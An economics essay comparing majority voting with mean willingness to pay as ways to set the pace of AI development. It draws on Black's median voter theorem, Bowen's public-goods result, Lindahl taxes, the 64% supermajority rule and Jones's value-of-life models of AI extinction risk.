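# Median voter outcomes versus mean willingness to pay on the pace of AI development

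## The choice of pace and two ways of adding up what people want

The pace of AI development is how fast companies and laboratories build and release more capable AI systems. Governments and companies can speed it up or slow it down, so a society can choose its pace. Most people in the United States would choose a slower one. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a national poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, found that 64% think AI is developing too quickly and 8% think it is developing too slowly.

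On those numbers, a majority vote would slow AI down. But a vote records only which way each person leans, not how much they care. Some people who favour speed have a lot to gain from it, such as shareholders in an AI company or patients whose disease an AI-designed drug might cure in time. Some people who want a slower pace care a lot about it, while others would hardly notice. An economist who wanted to know whether a change of pace was worth making would therefore ask what it is worth in money to each person and add up the answers. Because the vote depends on the median person's preference and the sum depends on the average value, the two methods can give opposite results for the same population. It isn't obvious which one a fair rule should favour.

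### Pace as a shared outcome

The pace of AI development can be treated as a single quantity that ranges from slower to faster. A legislature can slow development by requiring safety tests before a company trains or releases a model. Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and local councils can refuse permits for data centres, either of which limits the computing power available for training. Companies can also delay their own models. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one because China might gain an advantage.

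No one can choose the pace of AI development for themselves alone. A translator who dislikes AI can refuse to use it, but will still compete for work with translators who do, and will live with the consequences if somebody else's system escapes control. A patient waiting for a drug cannot buy a faster pace for just one household. This makes the pace what economists call a public good, something that everyone receives in the same amount, even if some people would rather have less of it.

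People can buy different amounts of an ordinary good, and their spending is a record of how much they value it. Someone who loves coffee, for example, buys more than someone who merely likes it. Individuals can't buy their own pace of AI development, so there is no such record of what they would pay for it, and a collective rule has to set a single pace for people who want different ones.

### Median, mean and intensity

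Suppose five people must decide whether to speed up AI development by one step. A copy-editor would need at least $300 a year to accept the change, a teacher $200 and a retired nurse $100. A shopkeeper would pay up to $50 a year for it, and a shareholder in an AI company up to $1,500. Their values, in dollars a year, are −300, −200, −100, +50 and +1,500.

The median is the middle value, the nurse's −$100. The mean is the total, +$950, divided by five, which is +$190. The notch therefore loses the vote three to two but passes the money test.

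The example uses two kinds of monetary measure. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get a change, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to put up with one. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses both to measure gains and losses in its guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024). Which measure suits a person depends partly on who has a right to the starting point. If the copy-editor is entitled to today's pace, the relevant figure is what she would accept to give it up. If the shareholder is entitled to the faster pace, it is what the copy-editor would pay to stop it, which is limited by her bank balance.

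Intensity is how much a person cares about getting their way. The copy-editor and the nurse vote the same way, although the copy-editor cares three times as much, measured in money. Congleton (2002), in *The Median Voter Model*, points out that ignoring intensity can leave gains from trade unrealized, since people who feel strongly may be willing and able to compensate the rest. The shareholder could pay $310 to the copy-editor, $210 to the teacher and $110 to the nurse, a total of $630, and still be $870 better off. All five would then prefer the faster pace.

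A change passes what economists call the compensation test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. If the winners keep the money, the three losers are left worse off.

The two statistics respond very differently to extreme values. If the shareholder's $1,500 became $150,000, the mean would jump to $29,890 and the median would stay at −$100. If it fell to $500, the total would be −$50 and both procedures would reject the notch. A distribution with a long tail on one side is skewed, and the tail drags the mean towards it and away from the median. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, a survey of methods for asking people what they would pay for public goods, show how large the gap can grow. If the logarithms of people's values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

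mean = median × e^(σ²/2).

When σ is 1, the mean is about 1.6 times the median, and when σ is 2, it is more than seven times the median. The log-logistic distribution, a similar curve with a fatter tail, can have an infinite mean even when its median is modest. In practice, people's incomes limit what they can pay, which caps the tail, but a handful of the highest survey answers can still determine the average.

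Those formulas describe goods that nobody dislikes, so the long tail can only be at the high end. Pace is different because people can hold extreme values on either side. If the copy-editor started to believe that each notch carried a real chance of catastrophe, and wanted $3,000 instead of $300, the mean would drop to −$350 and the median would again not change. A few people with a lot at stake can therefore pull the mean towards a slower pace as easily as towards a faster one.

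### The efficient pace and the utilitarian choice

The money test extends from one notch to the whole dial. Write v(i, p) for what person i would gain or lose, in money, if the pace were p and not today's. The efficient pace is the p that makes the total

V(p) = v(1, p) + v(2, p) + … + v(n, p)

as large as possible. At that point no change would gain the winners more than it costs the losers. The same idea underlies ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the procedure that EPA describes, analysts add up the changes in welfare across everyone affected, measured in money, and a policy is a move towards efficiency if the sum is positive. Because V(p) is just the number of people times the average value, the efficient pace is also the one with the highest mean.

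A utilitarian would add up wellbeing, which money measures unreliably. An extra $100 does more for someone who struggles with the rent than for someone with a second home. The elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which British officials use to weigh present against future benefits, sets it at 1.0. At that value, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

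This weighting can reverse the result for the five people. Suppose the shareholder consumes ten times as much as each of the other four, who all consume the same amount. Her $1,500 then adds about as much wellbeing as $150 would for one of the others. The weighted total is −300 − 200 − 100 + 50 + 150, or −$400, so the utilitarian rejects a notch that passed the efficiency test. The result reverses once she consumes roughly 2.7 times as much as each of the others. HM Treasury also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, which would reduce the weighted value of her $1,500 further, to about $75 and $47.

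Weighting by wellbeing doesn't always favour slower development. A poor patient who badly needs a new drug might be able to pay only $200 a year for a faster pace. That is $200 in a total of willingness to pay, however much the drug matters to the patient, and weighting by wellbeing would raise the figure. The efficient pace and the utilitarian choice are the same when an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone affected, but they can differ when the people with the largest sums at stake are unusually rich or poor.

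### The median voter theorem

The theory of majority voting is equally exact. The Scottish economist Duncan Black published its central result, the median voter theorem, in 1948. The Marquis de Condorcet came close in 1785 with the idea of a pivotal voter, but Congleton finds no clear statement of the theorem before Black's.

Black imagined a committee that votes on proposals two at a time. He was looking for "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority" (quoted from the paper in Vlek, 2009, *Duncan Black*). With three or more options, there may be no such motion. Black showed that one always exists if the committee has an odd number of members, the options lie along a line, and every member has single-peaked preferences. This means each member has one favourite point on the line and likes options less and less as they move away from it in either direction. Someone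 with single-peaked preferences about pace might like half the present speed of AI development best, three-quarters less, and the present speed less still.

Congleton illustrates the result with three friends who must eat lunch at the same restaurant. Al wants to spend $5, Bob $10 and Charlie $20, and each prefers prices closer to his own. Al votes with Bob for $10 over $20, and Charlie votes with Bob for $10 over $5. The $10 restaurant therefore beats any alternative. Bob is the median voter because as many of the friends want a more expensive lunch than he does as want a cheaper one.

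In the general proof, the number of voters, n, is odd, and m is the middle one of their favourite paces when ordered from slowest to fastest.

- Put m against any slower pace. Everyone whose favourite is m or faster prefers m, because the slower option lies further down the same side of their peak. That group includes the median voter and everyone on the faster side, at least (n + 1)/2 people, which is a majority.
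- Put m against any faster pace. By the same reasoning, everyone whose favourite is m or slower prefers m, and they too are a majority.

So m beats every alternative. With an even number of voters, there are two middle favourites, and if they tie, a chair has to choose between them.

The proof doesn't depend on how much anyone minds moving away from their preferred option. Charlie may care about a good lunch ten times as much as Al and Bob put together, and the vote still comes out at $10. Ignoring intensity has the advantage that nobody gains by exaggerating. If Charlie insists on a $100 lunch, the median is still $10, whereas averaging the friends' stated prices would move the result toward what he wants.

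Even if the friends reported their favourite prices honestly, the average, $11.67 here, would not be the efficient choice of lunch. Finding that choice requires knowing how much each friend would pay to move the group from one restaurant to another. Similarly, averaging people's ideal speeds of AI development, like voting, doesn't account for how strongly they hold their preferences, whereas the efficient pace depends on their mean willingness to pay.

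The theorem assumes single-peaked preferences, which is doubtful for a vote on the pace of AI. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, lists its other conditions: people vote for the option they prefer, anyone may propose any option at any time, and every vote is between two options. A single voter with two peaks can be enough to produce a voting cycle. Suppose one member of a three-person committee most wants the country to slow AI right down, would next choose to race ahead of its rivals, and regards a moderate pace as the worst of both. A second member ranks the paces fast, moderate, slow, and a third ranks them moderate, slow, fast. Fast then beats moderate, moderate beats slow, and slow beats fast, each by two votes to one. This is Congleton's three-person example of a cycle, with paces in place of his unnamed options.

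The other difficulty is that AI policy involves more than one question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international study of public preferences, found that people tend to prefer safety over innovation, public authority over self-regulation by companies, and international over national rules. Elite respondents were less inclined than others to put safety first but more inclined to want government in charge, so a person's position on one question is a poor guide to their position on another. With two or more dimensions, a median option exists only if voters' favourites are arranged very symmetrically, which Aldrich regards as exceedingly rare. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) give a weaker result in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. Under certain conditions, the mean voter's favourite cannot lose if a challenger needs 64% of the vote, but their mean voter is defined by the average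 of people's tastes, not by what anyone would pay.

Congleton, however, cites evidence that a single dimension explains 80 to 90% of recorded votes in the US Congress, so the one-dimensional model has worked better in practice than its simplicity suggests. It seems a reasonable starting point for a question as simple as whether AI development should go faster or slower.

Few countries would hold a referendum on the pace of AI, but Downs (1957), *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, extends the theorem to elections. It assumes that parties care only about winning office and that voters' positions range from 0 to 100. If most voters cluster in the middle, parties at 25 and 75 both move towards 50, because each gains more votes there than it loses at its own end. If voters bunch at the two extremes, the parties move apart. Grofman (2004), *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*,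 counts more than a dozen assumptions behind the convergence result and argues that parties should usually be expected to stop short of the middle, since candidates must also win primaries and voters care about more than policy. The median is therefore a good guide to the result of a referendum on pace, but a less reliable guide to what an elected government would do.

Majority voting and the money test are both coherent ways to turn many people's wishes into one pace, and Carson and Hanemann call the choice between median and mean "essentially a value judgment". That choice matters only where the two disagree. Howard Bowen showed in 1943, five years before Black's theorem, that they agree when people's values are, roughly, symmetrically spread. It therefore matters which way the values people place on AI's pace are skewed and, if the majority and average results differ, what anyone could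 do about the gap.

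## When a majority vote picks the efficient amount: Bowen's result

The economist Howard Bowen wanted to know whether a community can find out by voting how much it should spend on something that everyone shares, such as a road or a school. In *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (1943), he works out the ideal amount of such a good and the amount people would vote for if they split the bill equally. The two amounts match when the mean and the median of what people would pay for a little more of it are equal.

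### From marginal benefits to votes

As Bergstrom (1998) explains in *Allocation and Distribution*, Bowen drew a curve for each person showing what one more unit of a good is worth to them at each amount, and added the curves vertically. He added money values rather than quantities because every resident gets the same amount of a good like street lighting. For bread, by contrast, economists find total demand by adding up how many loaves each household would buy at a given price.

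Write b(i, q) for the most that person i would pay for one more unit when the community already has q units. This is i's marginal benefit. If a unit costs c, another one is worth buying as long as the marginal benefits add up to more than c, so the efficient amount is where

b(1, q) + b(2, q) + … + b(n, q) = c.

Dividing both sides by the number of people, n, gives

mean marginal benefit = c/n.

Now suppose people vote on the amount and split the cost equally, so that each pays c/n per unit. Voter i wants more as long as b(i, q) is above c/n. If marginal benefits fall as the amount rises, preferences are single-peaked, so the median voter's favourite wins. At that amount, half of the other voters would still pay more than c/n for an extra unit and half would pay less, which means that

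median marginal benefit = c/n.

Because the right-hand sides are the same, the vote picks the efficient amount exactly when the median and mean marginal benefits are equal at the amount it picks. A symmetric distribution of marginal benefits guarantees this, but a lopsided one can also satisfy it by coincidence.

This example uses a formula from the course notes *Examples of public goods decision processes, given logarithmic valuation* (2011). Suppose five residents split the cost of street lighting equally, and each hour of light per night costs $100 a month, or $20 per resident. With q hours of light already, the residents value an extra hour at 40/q, 60/q, 80/q, 100/q and 120/q dollars. The median resident wants four hours, because that is where 80/q equals $20. At four hours, the residents' marginal benefits are $10, $15, $20, $25 and $30. These add up to $100, the cost of an hour, so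 the vote picks the efficient amount.

Then the keenest resident takes a job with night shifts, and her marginal benefit rises from 120/q to 220/q. The median resident still wants four hours, so the vote doesn't change. But the marginal benefits at four hours now add up to $125, and the efficient amount is five hours. A majority buys too little when the mean is above the median and too much when it is below. Voting still does better here than private purchase. If residents bought lighting separately, the night worker would buy only 2.2 hours, the point at which her own marginal benefit falls to the full $100 cost, and nobody else would buy any.

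A majority vote can pick the efficient amount and still leave most people wanting a different one. *Inefficiency of Majority Rule* (2003), a textbook chapter, points out that with equal tax shares, people with high demand want more than the median voter's choice and people with low demand want less. In the first version of the lighting example, four of the five residents would have preferred a different number of hours.

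The pace of AI development imposes costs through lost wages, higher electricity prices or exposure to an accident rather than through a tax bill, and these costs differ from person to person. Bowen's argument still applies if we subtract from each person's marginal benefit the cost they bear. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) gives the rule for unequal cost shares. Leaving aside the effect of taxes on how much people work, a selfish voter favours more of a public good when their marginal valuation exceeds their own share of the cost. A vote on pace therefore settles where the median net value of going slightly faster is zero, while the efficient pace is where the mean net value is zero.

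### Five people choosing a pace

Suppose five people have ideal paces of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, on a scale where higher numbers are faster. Each person's loss in dollars is the square of the distance between the actual pace and their ideal, so someone whose ideal is 3 loses $1 at a pace of 4 and $4 at a pace of 5. The median ideal is 2 and the mean is 4.

| Ideal pace | Loss at the median pace, 2 | Loss at the mean pace, 4 |
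|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 100 | 64 |
| Total | 102 | 82 |

In a vote between the two paces, three people prefer 2, one prefers 4 and one is indifferent. Yet moving from 2 to 4 costs the three slower people $16 between them and saves the fifth person $36. (That leaves room for a side payment that would make all of them better off.)

The marginal values at a pace of 2 show why. With squared losses, the value to each person of going slightly faster is twice the distance from the current pace to their ideal, which gives −2, 0, 0, +2 and +20. The median is zero, so the vote settles on 2. The mean is +4, so going faster would still raise the total value. The total is highest at a pace of 4, the mean of the ideals, where the marginal values add up to zero.

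For any pace p, the total loss in this example is 82 + 5(p − 4)². The total loss is higher at the median than at the mean by the number of people times the squared gap between the median and the mean. That gap is never larger than the standard deviation of the ideals, so under equal squared losses, the total loss from the vote is never more than double the smallest possible loss. Here it is about 1.24 times the smallest possible loss.

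If the ideals are instead 12, 11, 11, 10 and 1, the outlier is the cautious person. The median is 11 and the mean is 9, so the majority now picks a pace that is too fast. The total loss is again 102 at the median and 82 at the mean.

In both versions, most people might call today's pace too fast. If today's pace were 5 in the first version, four of the five people would want to slow down, and the vote would set the pace at 2, below the efficient pace of 4. If it were 13 in the second, all five would want to slow down, and the vote would set the pace at 11, above the efficient pace of 9. So when a majority wants to slow down, the vote can slow AI too much or too little.

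With squared losses, each further step away from someone's ideal hurts more than the last, so a pace of 2 is very bad for the person at 12. If everyone instead loses $1 for each unit of distance, the total loss is $12 at a pace of 2 and $16 at a pace of 4, and the median is the best choice. The median is best for any set of ideals when losses rise in a straight line at the same rate for everyone. A few people with extreme ideals therefore do not by themselves make a majority vote inefficient, but they do if they would also pay much more than others for the next step towards their ideal.

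People may differ, too, in how quickly their losses grow. Let person i, with ideal x(i), lose w(i) times the squared distance, so that w(i) measures how much i minds each departure. The total loss is then smallest at

p = [w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + … + w(n)x(n)] / [w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n)].

This is the mean of the ideals, with each person's ideal weighted by how fast that person's loss grows. The simple average worked in the table only because all the weights were equal, which is rarely safe to assume.

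If the person at 12 has a weight of 4 and everyone else has a weight of 1, the efficient pace rises from 4 to 7. If the person at 1 has a weight of 21 instead, the efficient pace falls from 4 to 1.6, which is below the median, even though the only extreme ideal in the group is a fast one. The median is 2 in both cases. So we could not tell from a survey of people's ideal paces alone whether a majority vote would pick a pace that is too fast or too slow.

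### Votes on a single proposal

Most real votes are between a proposal and the status quo, not over a range of amounts. In these votes, the result agrees with the money test when the median gain and the mean gain have the same sign. This condition is easier to satisfy than Bowen's because the median and the mean needn't be equal. The signs differed in the case of the copy-editor and the shareholder, so the vote and the money test disagreed.

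*One Man, One Bid*, a paper on voting mechanisms, considers referendums in which neither side has an advantage beforehand, because voters' values are equally likely to favour either option. Majority voting can be inefficient despite this symmetry, because the mean and median of voters' actual values may favour different options. If each value is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, this happens about one time in five, even in a large electorate. The average gain or loss per person is tiny in such close cases, but the total across a country need not be.

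*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (Manski, 2024) examines what a vote can show about total wellbeing. Manski assumes that everyone must vote and that each person's wellbeing lies on a common scale from 0 to 1. Suppose everyone is at 0.6 today and 55% vote for a new policy. Those 55% expect to end up between 0.6 and 1, and the other 45% between 0 and 0.6. Average wellbeing under the new policy could therefore be anything from 0.33 to 0.82. That range always includes the status quo, so the vote alone cannot show which policy is better.

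One way to choose under this uncertainty is the minimax regret rule, which picks the policy whose largest possible mistake is smallest. Keeping the status quo could forgo a gain of up to 0.22, while switching could cause a loss of up to 0.27, so the rule keeps the status quo despite the 55% majority. Manski shows that, in general, the rule adopts the new policy only if the share of votes in favour is higher than average wellbeing today, so a change needs more votes when people are already better off.

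By that rule, a slowdown of AI with 64% support would pass if average wellbeing today were 0.5 and fail if it were 0.8. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the scale used to measure wellbeing. On the health scale that Manski gives as an example, 0 means being dead and 1 means perfect health, so a reasonably healthy population would score well above 0.64. Few proposals to speed up or slow down AI would then have enough support to pass.

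Manski contrasts his result with the earlier, more hopeful view of the social choice theorist Marcus Pivato, who called agreement between majority voting and utilitarianism "a mild assumption" and studied when it holds. The assumption is substantial for the pace of AI, where a few people may have very large sums or their lives at stake, and a vote can't be used to test it.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, argue that economists who evaluate a policy should look at the median of people's compensating variations alongside the mean. A person's compensating variation is the payment that would leave them as well off after a change as before it. If the change benefits them, this is their willingness to pay. The mean can hide inequality, and using the median avoids comparing how strongly different people feel. On a single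 proposal, approving the change when the median is positive gives the same result as a majority vote.

They also point out that ranking policies by the mean can produce cycles, which are more often associated with voting. Starting from today's position, policy B may have a higher average compensating variation than policy A, yet the average for a move from A to B may be negative. A government that used the money test to compare several paces could therefore get different answers depending on where it started.

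### Unequal incomes and taxes that restore the result

Bowen drew his curves "assuming a correct distribution of income". This assumption matters a good deal because what someone would pay for a public good usually depends on how much money they have. Bergstrom observes in his lecture notes that if it didn't, rich towns would choose the same public services as poor ones, which the evidence strongly contradicts.

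The efficient amount can therefore change when the distribution of money changes. In the lecture's example, Claude and Dorothy divide their resources between private goods and one public good, and Claude cares more about the public good. If they consume equal amounts of private goods, the efficient choice is to spend three-fifths of their combined resources on the public good. That fraction rises towards two-thirds as Claude's share of the private goods approaches 100%, and falls towards a half as Dorothy's share does. Likewise, "the efficient pace of AI development" means the efficient pace given today's distribution of money.

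Income differences can also make the median differ from the mean when everyone has the same tastes. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* (Bergstrom 1981, first published in 1979) shows that a majority vote is then generally inefficient if incomes are skewed, even with equal tax shares. Suppose five households have the same tastes and, after tax, consume $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $150,000 a year. Under Cobb-Douglas preferences, a standard assumption about tastes, the marginal benefit of a public good is proportional to private consumption. Mean consumption is $60,000 and median consumption is $40,000, so the mean marginal benefit is 1.5 times the median. At the amount the median household prefers, the marginal benefits add up to 1.5 times the marginal cost, so the vote provides too little of the good.

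In this special case, the efficient amount depends only on total consumption, not on how it is distributed. Redistributing the richest household's money would therefore leave the efficient amount unchanged and bring the amount chosen by majority vote closer to it.

Another remedy is to change the taxes. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that people pay for a public good in proportion to what it is worth to them. In the lighting example with the night worker, the five residents would pay 8%, 12%, 16%, 20% and 44% of the cost. Each of them would then want five hours, so the efficient amount would win unanimously.

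It is hard to find out what the lighting is worth to each resident. If the town asks, and charges people according to their answers, everyone has a reason to claim that they don't care. In the 2011 course notes, everyone but the night worker ends up reporting a value of zero, and the town gets 2.2 hours of light, the same as if the residents had never cooperated.

Bergstrom's solution, the pseudo-Lindahl equilibrium, needs less information. Taxes depend on income and other characteristics the government can observe, and a majority vote then sets the amount. The five households with identical tastes would pay in proportion to consumption, from about 7% of the cost for the poorest to 50% for the richest. Each household's share of the cost would match its share of the benefit, so they would all vote for the efficient amount.

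Tastes differ in practice, and Bergstrom proves the result only for certain kinds of society. The tax corrects for skew that comes from observable traits, but not for skew in the remaining differences in taste. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the result holds if those remaining differences are unrelated to income and have equal mean and median.

### The 64% rule

Bowen's result applies to a single quantity and a simple majority. Fifty years later, Caplin and Nalebuff reached the mean by raising the share of votes a challenger needs to 64%. Their theorem holds for policies with any number of dimensions, under two conditions.

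- For any two policies, a straight cut through the space of possible tastes must separate the people who prefer one from those who prefer the other. This is the case, for example, when everyone votes for whichever policy is nearer to their ideal.
- The distribution of tastes must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Such a distribution has a single hump, and its tails thin out at least as fast as those of an exponential distribution. The bell curve qualifies.

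Under these conditions, any straight cut through the average taste leaves at least 1/e of the voters, or 36.8%, on each side. The mean voter prefers their own favourite policy to any challenger, so the challenger's supporters all lie on the other side of a cut from the mean voter. Those supporters can make up at most 63.2% of the electorate, just short of 64%.

Suppose ideal paces follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The median is 0.69, and 63.2% of voters want a pace slower than 1. They could replace a pace of 1 with a slower one by simple majority, but not under the 64% rule. In the five-person example, 80% have ideals below the mean, because one person at 12 makes the tail too long for the theorem to apply. The log-normal distribution, a common choice for describing what people would pay, also fails the theorem's condition. The 64% rule is therefore guaranteed to protect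 the mean when skew is moderate, but not when it is extreme.

The 64% rule doesn't steer a society to the mean either. With a single dimension, a country keeps whatever pace it starts with if that pace lies between roughly the 36th and 64th percentiles of people's ideals. For AI, the starting pace is largely the one that companies have chosen. Other voting rules aim to reach the mean directly by letting people express how much they care.

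The theorem allows a rough inference from polls. If well over 63% of people want AI to go slower than it does now, and the distribution of ideal paces has no long tail on the fast side, then the mean ideal must also be slower than today's pace. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% think AI is developing too quickly, which is too close to that threshold to settle the question. Even a larger majority would only show that the mean ideal is slower than today's pace, and the mean ideal is the efficient pace only if everyone's losses grow at the same rate as the pace moves away from their ideal.

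### How well the assumptions fit AI

**One dimension.** People can want AI to go faster in medicine and slower in weapons, or to go slower only if other countries do the same. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, show that when a vote covers two such questions, a majority winner must meet a strict symmetry condition. The number of voters who want to move policy away from it in any given range of directions must exactly equal the number who want to move it in the opposite range. A small group that wanted faster medical AI and slower military AI would violate this condition if no equal group wanted the reverse.

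With equal squared losses, the efficient policy is still the average of people's ideals on each question. The money test therefore still has a winner, even though adding a second dimension can leave a majority vote without one.

Voters may sort themselves along a single line anyway. McMurray (2019), in *Why the Political World is Flat*, models elections in which voters share a common interest but disagree about which policies serve it. In the only stable outcome, candidates bundle issues that are logically related. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous has a reason to favour safety tests, chip controls and slower releases. These issues would form one dimension, although who should share in the profits might not fit on it.

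**Single-peaked preferences.** Bowen's derivation assumes that each increase in pace adds less net value than the last. That is reasonable for someone who weighs useful products against disruption at work. It is less reasonable for voters with two peaks, who prefer either a fast pace or a large slowdown to a moderate one. They may fear that a moderate slowdown would give up the lead to rival countries without making anyone safer.

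If enough people think this way, the total value of the pace to everyone may also have two peaks. The marginal benefits can then add up to zero at a pace that is better only than nearby paces, or even at the worst pace between the two peaks. A government would have to compare whole policies, such as an international pause and business as usual, because it could not rely on small steps to find the best pace.

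**Equal shares of cost and risk.** This is the assumption that AI most clearly breaks. Suppose one step faster is worth $10 to each of 100 people but costs 20 of them $60 each by putting them out of work. Eighty people gain $10 each and 20 lose $50 each, so the step wins by 80 votes to 20 even though the group loses $200. Now suppose the step instead costs everyone $10 and pays $60 each to 20 people, who might own shares in AI companies. It loses by 80 votes to 20, though it would add $200 in total. *Inefficiency of Majority Rule* warns of the first kind of mistake, in which a majority adopts something that harms others by more than it benefits itself, but the second kind is just as possible.

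The risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone seems to be shared more equally. But people disagree about how likely it is, and even two people who agree may be willing to pay different amounts to avoid it. For example, a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same chance of death.

Taxes of the kind Bergstrom proposed could bring votes closer to the efficient pace by charging people who visibly gain from AI and compensating those who visibly lose. Tax records show who owns shares in AI companies and who works in an exposed occupation, but not how much someone worries about human extinction. If fears and hopes about advanced AI account for most of the skew, a tax on observable traits would leave most of the gap between the vote and the efficient pace.

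**Informed voters.** Bowen assumes that voters know what the next unit is worth to them. Few people know what another year of faster AI progress would do to their wages or safety, and experts disagree. According to Congleton, a median voter whose expectations are wrong but unbiased still gets the policy they want on average, with errors in both directions, while one whose expectations are biased gets what they wrongly believe is good for them. Mean willingness to pay is subject to the same errors because it also depends on what people believe. It can be more sensitive to them, since one person's very large, mistaken valuation can move the mean, but that person has only one vote.

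When people disagree about facts, majority voting has an advantage that Bowen's framework leaves out. Condorcet noticed that a majority can be more accurate than its members. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of correctly judging whether a slower pace would be better for everyone, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if most voters have formed their view of AI from the same films or company announcements, their judgments are not independent. They will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more voters will not help much.

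## What a slower or faster pace is worth to different people

Whether a majority vote would set the pace of AI too slow or too fast depends on how people's valuations are spread, and so on what goes into each one. For a small step faster, most of a person's valuation comes from a change in income and a change in the risk of dying. Roughly,

value of the step = extra income + (m − d) × L.

Here m is how much the person expects better medicine to lower their risk of death, d is how much they expect the step to raise it through an AI catastrophe, and L is the rate at which they would trade money for safety. The extra income is negative for someone who expects to lose work to AI.

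Suppose three people each expect to earn $500 more a year and each have an L of $10 million. One thinks the step will lower their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which is worth $100, so they value the step at $600. Another thinks it will raise the risk by 1 in 10,000, which costs $1,000, so they value it at −$500. The third thinks it will raise the risk by 1 in 1,000, so they value it at −$9,500. They disagree only about the risk, but because L is so large, the third person's loss is many times bigger than the first person's gain or the second person's loss. People do disagree this much about AI, and even experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost nothing to very high.

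### The price of a small risk

L is what economists call the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not how much they would accept in exchange for certain death.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, applies this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US output per person, which is about $85,000, but it covers all the years a person has left. For someone with 40 years to live, it comes to $2,500 a year.

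This is what people would pay to remove the risk completely. Their willingness to pay for a slower pace depends on how much of the risk it would remove. A slower pace that lowered the risk of death from 1% to 0.9% would be worth about $10,000 per person, before subtracting the income and medical progress people would give up.

Jones's calculation leaves out future generations, so it doesn't depend on any view about how much they matter. It also assumes that a 1% chance that everyone dies is as bad for each person as a 1% chance of dying alone. Many people would think extinction is worse and would pay more to reduce the risk.

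### Large risks, and the gap between paying and accepting

By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million and avoiding a 50% risk would be worth $5 million. Few people could raise either sum. The multiplication works for small risks because a small payment hardly changes how someone lives. Larger payments require people to give up things that matter more and more to them.

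Jones runs into this problem when he calculates how much a country should spend on reducing AI risk. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. A simplified formula puts the best level of spending at 40% of GDP a year. Jones notes that this is too large for the simplification to be valid. The formula treats the last dollar given up as no more painful than the first, and it understates how quickly extra safety work becomes less effective. The full solution puts the best level at 15.8% of GDP.

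A function from an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), shows how the multiplication breaks down for one person. Let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of today's, and let their wellbeing be 7 − 1/c, with death counted as zero. Wellbeing today is then 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich the person becomes. Jones chose the numbers so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which is roughly the US average.

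Suppose this person consumes $40,000 a year and faces a single, immediate risk of death, d. The most they would pay to avoid it, as a share of their consumption every year from now on, is 6d/(1 + 6d). The least they would accept to face it is 6d/(1 − 7d).

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most they would pay, per year | Least they would accept, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,300 | $2,600 |
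| 5% | $12,000 | $9,200 | $18,500 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $15,000 | $80,000 |
| 20% | $48,000 | $21,800 | No amount is enough |
| 50% | $120,000 | $30,000 | No amount is enough |

At 1%, the three figures are close together. At 10%, the person would need at least $80,000 a year to accept a risk that they would pay only $15,000 a year to avoid. Their preferences are the same in both columns, but the amounts differ because they can pay only out of what they have and can ask for any amount. Above a risk of one in seven, no payment is enough, because even unlimited wealth could raise their wellbeing only from 6 to 7, and they would have less than a six in seven chance of living to enjoy it.

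Whether we assume that people have a right to today's pace or must pay to keep it barely matters when the risk is small, but it can decide the result for the large risks that some people attribute to advanced AI.

### How quickly extra income loses its value

The function above has a curvature, the elasticity that HM Treasury sets at 1.0, of 2. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to them with a curvature of 2, and an eighth as much with 3. Curvature matters for the pace of AI because it determines how much good the extra income would do.

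In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. It is worth running as long as the growth rate divided by the risk (here 10) exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

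With a curvature of 1, it takes a 55-fold increase in consumption to raise the value of life from 6 to 10. Society should therefore run the AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of extinction of about 33%. With a curvature of 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a curvature of 3, it should stop at 2%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be 5, and society should not run the AI at all in any of the three cases. (Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration.)

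He then considers a simpler case, in which AI carries a single risk of extinction at the start, and asks how large that risk can be before AI is no longer worth having. The answer depends on whether AI also makes people live longer.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
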